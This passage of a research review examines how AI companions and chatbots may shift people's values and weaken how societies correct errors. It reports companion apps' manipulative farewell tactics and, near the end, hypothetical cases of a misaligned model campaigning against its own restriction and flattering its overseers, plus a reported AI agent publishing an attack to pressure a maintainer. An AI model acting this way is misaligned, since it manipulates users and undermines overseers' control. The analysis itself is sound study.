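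Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation in 37.4 per cent of cases on average, from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, some hinted at a secret, and some acted out grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this; it is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 people, who each chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When Jessie replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of those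 who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that uses them may eventually lose customers.

This is strong evidence that a companion can keep people talking after they have decided to stop, but an extra minute and a half of conversation doesn't change anyone's values. Longer conversations matter here because trust, imitation and comparison all take time to work. If a company trains a companion to maximise the time people spend with it, training will also reward anything that makes them want less from other people, since people who see less of others have more free time. This can happen even if nobody at the company intends it.

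### When a change of values is legitimate

Friends and teachers change our values too, and we are often grateful. A teacher may get a bored teenager to love poetry, or a friend's generosity may make you ashamed of your own meanness. If changing someone's values were wrong in itself, most good teachers would be doing wrong. *SHAPE* (2023), a framework for judging influence, therefore treats influence as acceptable unless it has a specific property that makes it wrong. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes permissible changes of preference from manipulation. It is hard to find a test that reliably tells the two apart.

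One way to judge a change in someone's values is by whether they endorse it afterwards. Suppose a nurse with a bad temper uses a companion to practise patience, and a year later she cares more about being kind than about winning arguments and is glad of the change. It passes the test, as it should. But if the companion had instead taught her to care very little about anyone else, and she was glad about that too, that change would also pass, because she would be judging it by the values it gave her. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for users who had handed value judgements to an AI. They did not count a change as a distortion if the user had reflected on it and felt that the new view was authentically their own.

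Franklin and colleagues draw attention to preferences about how one's own preferences should change, and the nurse plainly had one about her temper. But asking her beforehand might still have given the wrong answer, because people also object in advance to changes that turn out well. Many people at 18 would have been appalled by what they care about at 40, and some of them would have been wrong.

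Another candidate is openness. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear case of hidden influence. In the study, 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, and then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that did not try to persuade them.

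The study is small, and it measured judgements of particular acts rather than general values. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway, though the researchers report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. If a company did the same to its customers, it would rightly fail the openness test.

However, the test is too easy to pass. A companion app could truthfully announce on its first screen that it will try to make you prefer its company to other people's. That disclosure would pass the test but do very little to protect a lonely 16-year-old who taps "accept". The test is also too strict in other cases. A teacher who assigns a novel hoping it will make her students kinder doesn't usually tell them so, and few people would think she had wronged them.

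A third test is whether the influencer's interests match the person's. This helps explain why the farewell tactics seem objectionable, since the app gains from the delay and the user doesn't. But a piano teacher who charges by the lesson also gains when a pupil keeps coming back, and if the pupil ends up loving music, the fees don't make that love illegitimate. The way a company makes money also doesn't reliably predict how its companion behaves. Chai carried advertisements and Replika did not, yet Replika used manipulative farewells more than twice as often.

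A change can also pass all three tests even though many people would find it sad. Suppose a health service gives a companion to a widower whose son hardly ever visits. The service makes no money from it and sincerely wants him to be happy. Over a year, the companion helps him stop wanting the visits, and he suffers less. If the service explained its aim beforehand and he was glad afterwards, the change would pass.

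Whether it is then legitimate depends on what you think a good life is. The service has benefited him if a good life consists of getting what you want or feeling content. But if a good life includes being close to other people, whether or not you want to be, he has lost something even though he no longer has any reason to complain.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most AI systems that interact with people will affect those people's preferences, whether or not developers intend it. The paper compares eight definitions of what it would mean for an AI to serve people whose preferences it can change. Each definition either permits influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious.

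### What the trials measured

None of the longer trials of chatbot companionship described here measured users' values. The best known is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

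Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and so did socialising. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so these changes could have come from the holidays or the time of year. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who could choose their topics. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after allowing for how they started. But the researchers did not control how long people used it, and someone having a bad month may well talk to a chatbot more.

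The same trial included a question closer to values. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports whether participants said they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a human, both or neither.

| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
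| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations made people more willing to confide in an AI. But their values may not have changed. The participants may have discovered that ChatGPT was better at listening than they had expected, while still wanting the same things from a confidant. In other experiments by Shi and colleagues, five minutes of conversation was enough to raise people's opinion of how supportive an AI can be. The participants also reported only what they would do, and nobody checked whom they actually turned to.

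In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a chatbot seeks a relationship. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

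At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Yet people who talked to the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month their intention to seek AI companionship was 5.8 points higher. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and very warm ones put people off. Among all participants, 23 per cent came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. The warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

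A person's wants are closer to their values than their loneliness is. But Kirk and colleagues did not ask what users would now give up for the companion, which we would need to know to tell whether their values had changed. For example, a user who looks forward to an evening chat with a companion may still cancel it as soon as a friend calls.

In the much longer Character.AI study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing, though the associations were small. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Users may have seen less of their friends because of their companions, or turned to companions after losing touch with friends. More than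 60 per cent of the original users didn't answer the second survey, and they may have fared differently.

Rahman and colleagues did measure values, but over a much shorter period and with ordinary assistants. They gave 200 American adults a series of real dilemmas and had them complete a version of the values questionnaire after each one. For the second dilemma, some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or promote any values. Even so, the people who talked to them gave more weight to their own interests, relative to other people's, than the control group. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, and it had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone faced without AI.

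A shift that fades so quickly may never build up into a lasting one, but it could still affect how someone lives. A person who consults a chatbot before every difficult decision would make each one while the shift lasted. She might act more selfishly for years without scoring as more selfish on a questionnaire she filled in after the shift had faded. We don't know whether the same shift occurs with companions. Researchers could learn a good deal by adding the values questionnaire to a year-long survey like the one by Zhang and colleagues, and more by also randomly assigning people to use a companion.

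### What companions do for people

Many people use AI for company, and some of them clearly benefit. In a survey by Kirk and colleagues, a third of the British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) suggests that companions help mainly because they make people feel heard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises experiments in which companions relieved loneliness temporarily, including over a week of use. They worked better than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study it cites, 3 per cent of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. These are users' own accounts, but the benefit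 is very large even if only some of them are right.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found no lasting benefit. Its participants also felt better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, though the effect weakened over the month. They were a cross-section of British adults, many of whom presumably had enough company already. Temporary relief is worth a lot more to someone who has nobody to talk to, and for that person a companion may replace an evening alone rather than an evening with friends.

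Companions may also change values for the better. The young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said their AI partners had made them more confident about future relationships with people and helped them learn to communicate. They also said they better understood what they wanted from a partner. For someone who has put up with bad treatment, finding human partners harder to accept could be an improvement. A person who has learned to expect basic respect and one who can no longer tolerate disagreement could give the same answer on a questionnaire, so researchers would have to ask which demands people had stopped accepting.

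### Rules for companions

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship and meet a user's social needs. Operators must make certain disclosures to users and have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, according to Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026). From 2027, they must also report on that procedure every year. People harmed by a violation can sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis lists effects on real-world relationships among the concerns behind the law, but the law's main requirements deal with disclosure and self-harm.

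Newer rules for children go further. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) describes a law signed in September that turns off a companion's long-term memory and notifications by default, and limits children to an hour at a stretch and two hours a day. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 forbids companions to flatter under-18s, claim a personal relationship with them or ask them unprompted emotional questions, according to The Indian Express' *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press (2026) that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

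These laws target some of the ways a companion could change users' values, though legislators wrote them mainly to prevent other harms. Time limits reduce exposure, and a ban on flattery makes users less tempted to judge their friends against the companion. Turning off memory may achieve less, because in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. However, the participants were adults and the trial lasted only a month. Adults in New York get a reminder at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, but the man who gave up on his friends already knew that.

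## Slow damage to how a society forms its beliefs

A society finds its mistakes through work that most people never see. A reporter reads the town council's accounts, a Wikipedia editor removes an invented quotation, and a programmer explains on a public forum why the official instructions don't work. The threat is that AI reduces the amount of this work or makes it less effective, so errors last longer and spread further.

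AI can damage how a society forms its beliefs even if nobody sets out to persuade anyone and every user gets accurate answers. Suppose the residents of a town start asking a chatbot about the council instead of reading the local newspaper. The answers are accurate because the chatbot takes them from the newspaper. The newspaper loses its subscribers and closes, and two years later the council gives a contract to the mayor's brother. The residents don't find out, because no reporter covers the council any more.

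*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) calls this kind of harm systemic because it builds up from many people's actions, with no single culprit or event behind it. Four mechanisms could produce it: many people may rely on the same few models, human sources may lose readers and income, models may learn from text that earlier models shaped, and people may dismiss real evidence as fake. These don't have to occur together; for example, a newspaper can go bankrupt while its readers' opinions stay as varied as before.

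### A jury that consults one model

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about majority votes on questions with one right and one wrong answer. If all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their votes are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one. Take 101 people who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is

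Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 101. The group does much better than its members because their mistakes mostly cancel out.

Now suppose they all follow a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, but they now all make the same mistakes, so the majority is also right only 80 per cent of the time. The majority's error rate rises from about one in 50 to one in five.

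The mistakes also become harder to correct, because when everyone follows the model and it is wrong, nobody has the right answer. When the 101 people judge independently and the majority is wrong, more than 45 of them nearly always still have the right answer and can argue for it.

Most people don't follow a chatbot on everything. Suppose each person follows the chatbot with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgement, which is right with probability 0.6. Each person is then right with probability 0.6 + 0.4π when the chatbot is right, and 0.6(1 − π) when it is wrong.

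| How often each person follows the model | Each person's accuracy | Majority's accuracy when the model is wrong | Majority's accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% of the time | 62% | 79% | 96% |
| 20% | 64% | 34% | 87% |
| 30% | 66% | 5% | 81% |
| 50% | 70% | about 0% | 80% |
| Always | 80% | 0% | 80% |

Most of the damage occurs at fairly low levels of reliance. The turning point comes once people follow the model more than one time in six, because 0.6(1 − π) then falls below one half. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives a general form of this threshold for an "opinion leader" whom voters sometimes copy. A large enough group is almost certain to be right below the threshold, however bad the leader is, but this is no longer guaranteed above it.

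Karge also shows that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two people's votes is π². When π is one in six, the correlation is only about 0.03. A large group's judgement could therefore suffer badly while its members still seemed to disagree about as much as before.

The example depends heavily on its assumptions, especially the assumption that voters' errors are independent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that voters share evidence, concepts and methods, so their errors are correlated even if they never speak to each other. Real groups were probably never 98 per cent accurate. If everyone used to read the same misleading newspaper, replacing it with a model may do no harm.

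Small groups also have less accuracy to lose by following the model. Fifteen independent people who are each right 60 per cent of the time reach the right answer by majority vote 79 per cent of the time, so they would do slightly better to follow the model. Voting makes matters worse when people are usually wrong. A majority of 101 independent people who are each right 40 per cent of the time is right only about 2 per cent of the time, so they would do much better to follow the model.

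### Whether real groups behave like this

The jury follows the model's answers without learning from them, but people can also use AI as a teacher. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on diagnosing cancer, some participants had AI help with 15 cases and then judged 15 more without it. On the later cases, they were right 87.7 per cent of the time individually and 93.2 per cent as a committee, compared with 77.8 and 82.1 per cent for people who had no AI help. Those who had received help also shared fewer errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly found that combining separate judgements from people and an AI was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

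People who consult several AI models may not be getting independent opinions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which suggests that asking all three is little better than asking one.

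Part of that correlation comes from the way Spiro measured it. If three forecasters sensibly give every event a 30 per cent chance, their forecasts are all too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. Their errors are then perfectly correlated, even though none of them has made a mistake. The models are also out of date, but rival companies still train their models on much of the same text, which is one reason to expect newer ones to share errors.

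Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On Metaculus, the forecasting site that supplied the questions, predictions shifted in the models' direction after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but no more than they would have if people had just been learning from events. This is weak evidence that the errors aren't spreading, because the later predictions date from about two months after the launch, when few people can have depended on a chatbot. The study also had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. And Metaculus users were much better forecasters than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

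### Converging work and opinions

Convergence is easier to find in what people make. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research, describes brainstorming experiments in which ideas produced with AI were less varied than people's own. In the most extreme case, 6 per cent of ChatGPT's ideas for toys were unique, compared with 100 per cent of the human ones. The review also describes a study of 52,000 players on a chess site. AI feedback improved their play, but they increasingly chose the same openings as one another.

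Writing shows a similar pattern. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help made individual stories better but more alike. Gesnot (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, mentions a study in which Indian writers who accepted suggestions from a Western model shifted towards a Western style. This loss of variety may be avoidable. In *Human-AI Synergy*'s own experiment, groups of only AI agents started well but their work became less varied over time, while mixed groups of people and agents started worse but improved and kept more of their variety.

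None of this necessarily damages a society's ability to correct itself. If everyone stopped believing that vaccines cause autism, opinions would converge and the public would be better informed. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) accepts that similar output isn't a problem in itself, and is more concerned with the possibility that a few companies may come to decide which subjects and viewpoints people encounter. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. That is reassuring about individual belief drift, but it is harder to tell what it means for a society, because we would need to know whether they converged on something true and whether anyone was still looking for reasons to doubt it.

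According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who receive AI advice admit ignorance less often, even when the advice is wrong and they stand to gain from being accurate. This finding bears more directly on correction, because people who admit ignorance let others know that a question is still open.

### Human sources that lose readers and contributors

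People who use a source often help maintain it. A programmer who searches a public forum may stay to answer someone else's question, but one who asks a chatbot gets an answer in private and leaves nothing for the next person.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites evidence that this is already happening. Activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, apparently because people now ask AI instead. People also read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Fewer contributions don't necessarily mean less knowledge, since many questions on such sites repeat old ones. The loss is more serious if experienced people stop discussing new problems in public.

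The three researchers built a mathematical model to find out how far such a decline could go. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study their own problem also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. They get almost none of the benefit from this, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to study. When an AI gives them excellent specific advice, they study less.

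With slightly simplified notation, shared knowledge in the next period is

X′ = 1 / (1/(X + E) + d).

Here X is how precisely people know the general facts now, E is how much their effort adds to that precision in each period, and d is how fast changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. Suppose d is 0.1 and E is 5. If X starts at 5, effort raises it to 10, and changes in the world then bring it back to 1/(1/10 + 0.1) = 5, so it stays at 5 from one period to the next. If AI reduces E from 5 to 2, X falls to about 3.6 and stays there, so people know less but their knowledge doesn't collapse.

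The collapse comes from a further assumption, that general knowledge makes specific knowledge useful. When there is less general knowledge, people have less reason to study, and E falls again. If effort responds strongly enough to its rewards and the AI is accurate enough, shared knowledge shrinks to nothing. The AI's advice is then useless, because nobody has the general knowledge needed to apply it. Technically, zero knowledge is a stable state if the cost of effort e is proportional to eᵅ, with α between 1 and 1.25.

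*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) takes the model seriously but points out that its main result depends on how strongly effort responds, which nobody has measured. It also questions the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI does create some, and shared knowledge then settles at a low level instead of zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model replaces everybody at once in each period. In a real society, generations overlap, so older people who learned before AI can go on teaching.

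The proposed remedies are also disputed. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents while shared knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on the accuracy of their advice. *Cognitive Commons* argues that deliberately inaccurate AI is politically and commercially unrealistic in most cases. Both papers favour better ways of pooling what people learn, which always helps in the model.

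Economists and philosophers also use "knowledge collapse" for another process. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) uses it for a gradual narrowing of the information that people can get, even if the total amount stays large. Peterson models knowledge as a bell curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Members of a community can pay full price to learn from the whole curve, or use a cheaper AI that draws mostly from the middle. The public then estimates the curve from the 100 most recent things its members have learned. When AI is 20 per cent cheaper, that estimate is 2.3 times further from the truth than when there is no discount.

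The damage can happen without anyone in this community believing anything false. The Decoder quotes an example from Peterson in which a user asks what causes inflation and the model answers "monetary policy". The answer is reasonable, but a user who hears only that will not learn about the other explanations. The result depends on the AI leaving out rare ideas and on people not looking for them. Peterson stresses that people can look for them if they think it worthwhile, and a user can also ask a chatbot for the less popular explanations.

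### Models that learn from text models have shaped

Models learn from what people write, and people increasingly write with help from models. A later model may therefore treat text that partly repeats an earlier model's output as fresh evidence from people.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) works out when this kind of double counting becomes dangerous. In its model, a group of users and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes observations, tells the AI what they believe, and gets back a summary of everyone's beliefs. The users treat that summary as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs.

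Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. On every round trip, the influence of an old belief is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this number is 0.9, old evidence fades, and after 50 round trips it has about 0.5% of its original weight. New observations then bring the group to the truth. If the number is 1.1, the evidence has 117 times its original weight after 50 trips. The group becomes certain of whatever the first few observations suggested, and later ones make almost no difference. With 100 users, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1.

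The theorem treats any estimate other than the exact truth as false, so it doesn't show how far wrong the group will be. The model also leaves out users who talk to each other and people who discount what the AI tells them because they know where it came from. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities not learned from people could counter lock-in.

They also simulated 100 people discussing four contentious topics, such as whether a shrinking population is a good thing. Each simulated person repeatedly consulted an authority that only summarised the group's views. In every run the group converged on an extreme position. But the same small language model played all the people and the authority, which may partly explain why they agreed.

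The most interesting evidence comes from a year of ChatGPT conversations with 167,062 users. The researchers measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, particularly on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe, since someone may use a new version for different tasks without changing their mind about anything.

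How quickly an AI retrains on the beliefs of people it influences may affect what they learn. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) modelled this feedback loop. When the AI updated too quickly, no way of weighting different groups' views reliably improved learning across a broad range of societies. Several local or specialised systems did reliably improve it, because an error in one didn't spread to the rest. Replacing them with a single global system always made learning worse on at least one subject.

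Keeping AI-written text out of the training data would solve only part of the problem. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found that a model's answers became narrower when the web pages it consulted contained its own earlier answers. An article on the best films ever made can have the same effect if a journalist gets the list from ChatGPT but writes every word herself, and a detector of AI text would not flag it. *RAG Collapse* notes that writers who rely on Google's top results already cause something similar, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce. Using models that differ from each other might help, as the title of *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests, but Spiro's results raise doubts about how different the leading models are.

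### Real evidence that people dismiss as fake

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a real crowd waiting for Kamala Harris in Detroit was an AI fake. A politician who denied a photograph used to have to explain how somebody had forged it, but now that convincing fakes are common, he only has to point out that software can do it. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

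An organised disinformation campaign can add to the problem, and Bales lists distrust of reliable information among the harms it causes. But the liar's dividend only requires people to know that good fakes exist, so it can arise without a campaign or even an actual fake. A well-meant public warning about fakes could therefore increase it.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report of a real scandal as misinformation gained more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic was largely ineffective against video, and it didn't reduce general trust in the media. That is fairly reassuring about the wider damage, but the researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake videos were much harder to make, so the same experiments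 might well give different results today.

### What happens when institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest argument in this area. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because they have always depended on people's work. For example, a government that depends on taxes from educated workers has a reason to pay for schools. That reason would weaken if most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies.

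They apply the same reasoning to culture. Ideas have always needed people to remember them and pass them on. This set a rough limit on how harmful an idea could be, because a community that adopted a destructive enough idea tended to fail, and the idea disappeared with it. Once AI systems can also create, select and spread ideas, an idea could flourish because it suits those systems. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the material ended up in training data. Later models from other companies could imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

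Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a decline would be hard to stop even if people noticed it, because the same change would weaken the means of stopping it. Companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to influence both politics and public opinion, and anyone who refused to use AI would fall behind competitors who used it. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone coordinating it.

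This argument about what could happen is supported by historical analogies and depends on AI becoming a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The historical claim is also questionable, because governments that needed their workers and soldiers have often lied to them and banned their newspapers. Dependence on people is therefore at best a partial protection for honest institutions.

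### The case that AI improves what people know

A free, patient and usually accurate source of answers greatly helps someone who has no library, doctor or educated relatives. AI can also persuade people whom ordinary corrections don't. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. The participants then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated more than 99 per cent of a sample of the model's claims true.

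In the jury example's terms, these people's own judgement on the question is worse than a coin toss, so a shared source helps them. The study is strong evidence that AI can correct false beliefs. But the model could answer questions about the 9/11 attacks because engineers, investigators and reporters had spent years establishing what happened. A chatbot can spread their findings effectively and still take away the readers who would pay for the next investigation.

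Relying on AI to judge news may also leave people worse at doing it alone. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a four-week study, AI help raised people's accuracy in judging news by about 21 percentage points. Their accuracy when judging new items alone declined over the course of the study. This may not matter much to people who always have the AI to hand, but it matters more to everyone else, because people who can't spot an error without the AI are unlikely to catch the AI's own mistakes.

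Simulations suggest that even occasional checking helps a great deal. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work by Collins and colleagues on simulated populations whose members could learn for themselves or copy an AI. Access to the AI alone did not make the population better off in the long run, because copying takes little effort but adds no new information. The population did benefit when people who had copied a bad answer went back and worked out a better one.

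### Why the cause is hard to establish

Newspapers were losing readers and money long before ChatGPT because of free websites, social media and the collapse of classified advertising. Trust in institutions has fallen for reasons that have nothing to do with computers. *Cognitive Commons* also describes a long history of similar alarms about earlier technologies, so a worrying trend that coincides with a new technology is not enough to show that the technology caused it.

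Small effects are especially hard to detect. Suppose a newspaper that was losing 5 per cent of its readers a year starts losing 7 per cent. In the first year, the difference could easily be due to a price rise or a dull election. After ten years, the newspaper has 48 per cent of its original readers instead of 60 per cent, which could determine whether it can still afford an investigative reporter.

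Researchers can make some progress by comparing places or subjects that AI has affected to different degrees. In research that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Relative to these, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's launch. This is much better evidence than a decline in activity alone, but such comparisons get harder as AI spreads, because soon there may be no similar group that doesn't use it.

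Activity is also only a rough proxy for whether errors now last longer. Researchers could measure that more directly by sampling false statements from Wikipedia's editing history and comparing how long they survived before and after 2022, both on subjects where people now mostly ask a chatbot and on subjects where they don't.

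## Cases that fit several threats, and whether one ability underlies them all

Some cases fit more than one of the five threats. The table compares four invented cases using the same five questions. In the second case, the model is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend.

| Case | Who, if anyone, wants the change? | Who is the target? | What changes? | How fast? | What would show it? |
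|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company secretly tells its companion app to favour a political party | The company | Users who trust the companion | A belief or a vote, perhaps a value | Months | The hidden instruction comes to light, and users whose companion had it vote differently from similar users |
| A misaligned model campaigns among the public against a law that would restrict it | The model | Voters and legislators | A belief, then a law | Weeks or months | Records trace the campaign to the model and contain no human order for it |
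| A model flatters its own developers about their safety work | Possibly nobody, possibly the model | People who are both its users and its overseers | A belief, then an approval | Weeks of conversation, then one decision | The model praises a weak safety plan more when it has reason to think the reader wrote it |
| An honest adviser has almost everyone following it | Nobody | A whole society | The habit of checking | Years | The adviser's rare mistakes last longer and spread further than mistakes used to |

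### A companion with a party

The companion app is a case of propaganda, because somebody chose the party in advance. But it works through trust users have built up over months, which an anonymous account on a social network doesn't have. The company also has no trouble finding an audience, because people open a companion app to talk to it.

The company might need only one line of hidden instructions. Akbulut and colleagues point out that an instruction that only states a goal can look harmless, unlike an explicit instruction to manipulate people.

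Secrecy probably helps the company. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that models were less persuasive in conversations about economic misconceptions when people perceived them as politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning, which some participants read before talking to a model that was trying to change their views. In one study, others also learned the model's specific motives. But a warning is easier to act on when you have just started using a chatbot than when you have confided in it for a year, so we can't assume that it would protect the app's users as well.

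The case gets harder if the company never mentions the party and instead has the companion encourage users to care more about loyalty and less about fairness, expecting them to come to support the party on their own later. This is still propaganda, because an operator has chosen the goal, but a survey of voting intentions might show no change for a year. Investigators therefore need to find out separately who wants a change and what is changing.

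### A model with a cause of its own

The campaigning model has the same targets as a propagandist, and some of the same defences, such as closing its accounts, would work against it. But tracing the posts to their source would not lead investigators to a government that could be sanctioned. The developers would also have to ask whether a model that campaigns against restrictions is misleading them about other things, a concern that doesn't arise with a propagandist's software.

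It can be very hard to establish whose goal an AI agent was pursuing. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected some code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. A personal attack on him, about 1,100 words long, then appeared on the agent's blog. Shambaugh describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. The operator said that most of their instructions to the agent were a few words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

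The file describing the agent's personality included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI.

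Shambaugh was also an overseer in a small way, because he decided whether to accept the code. He took the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting it. If he was right, the public was only a way to pressure him, and the attack was closer to coercion than persuasion.

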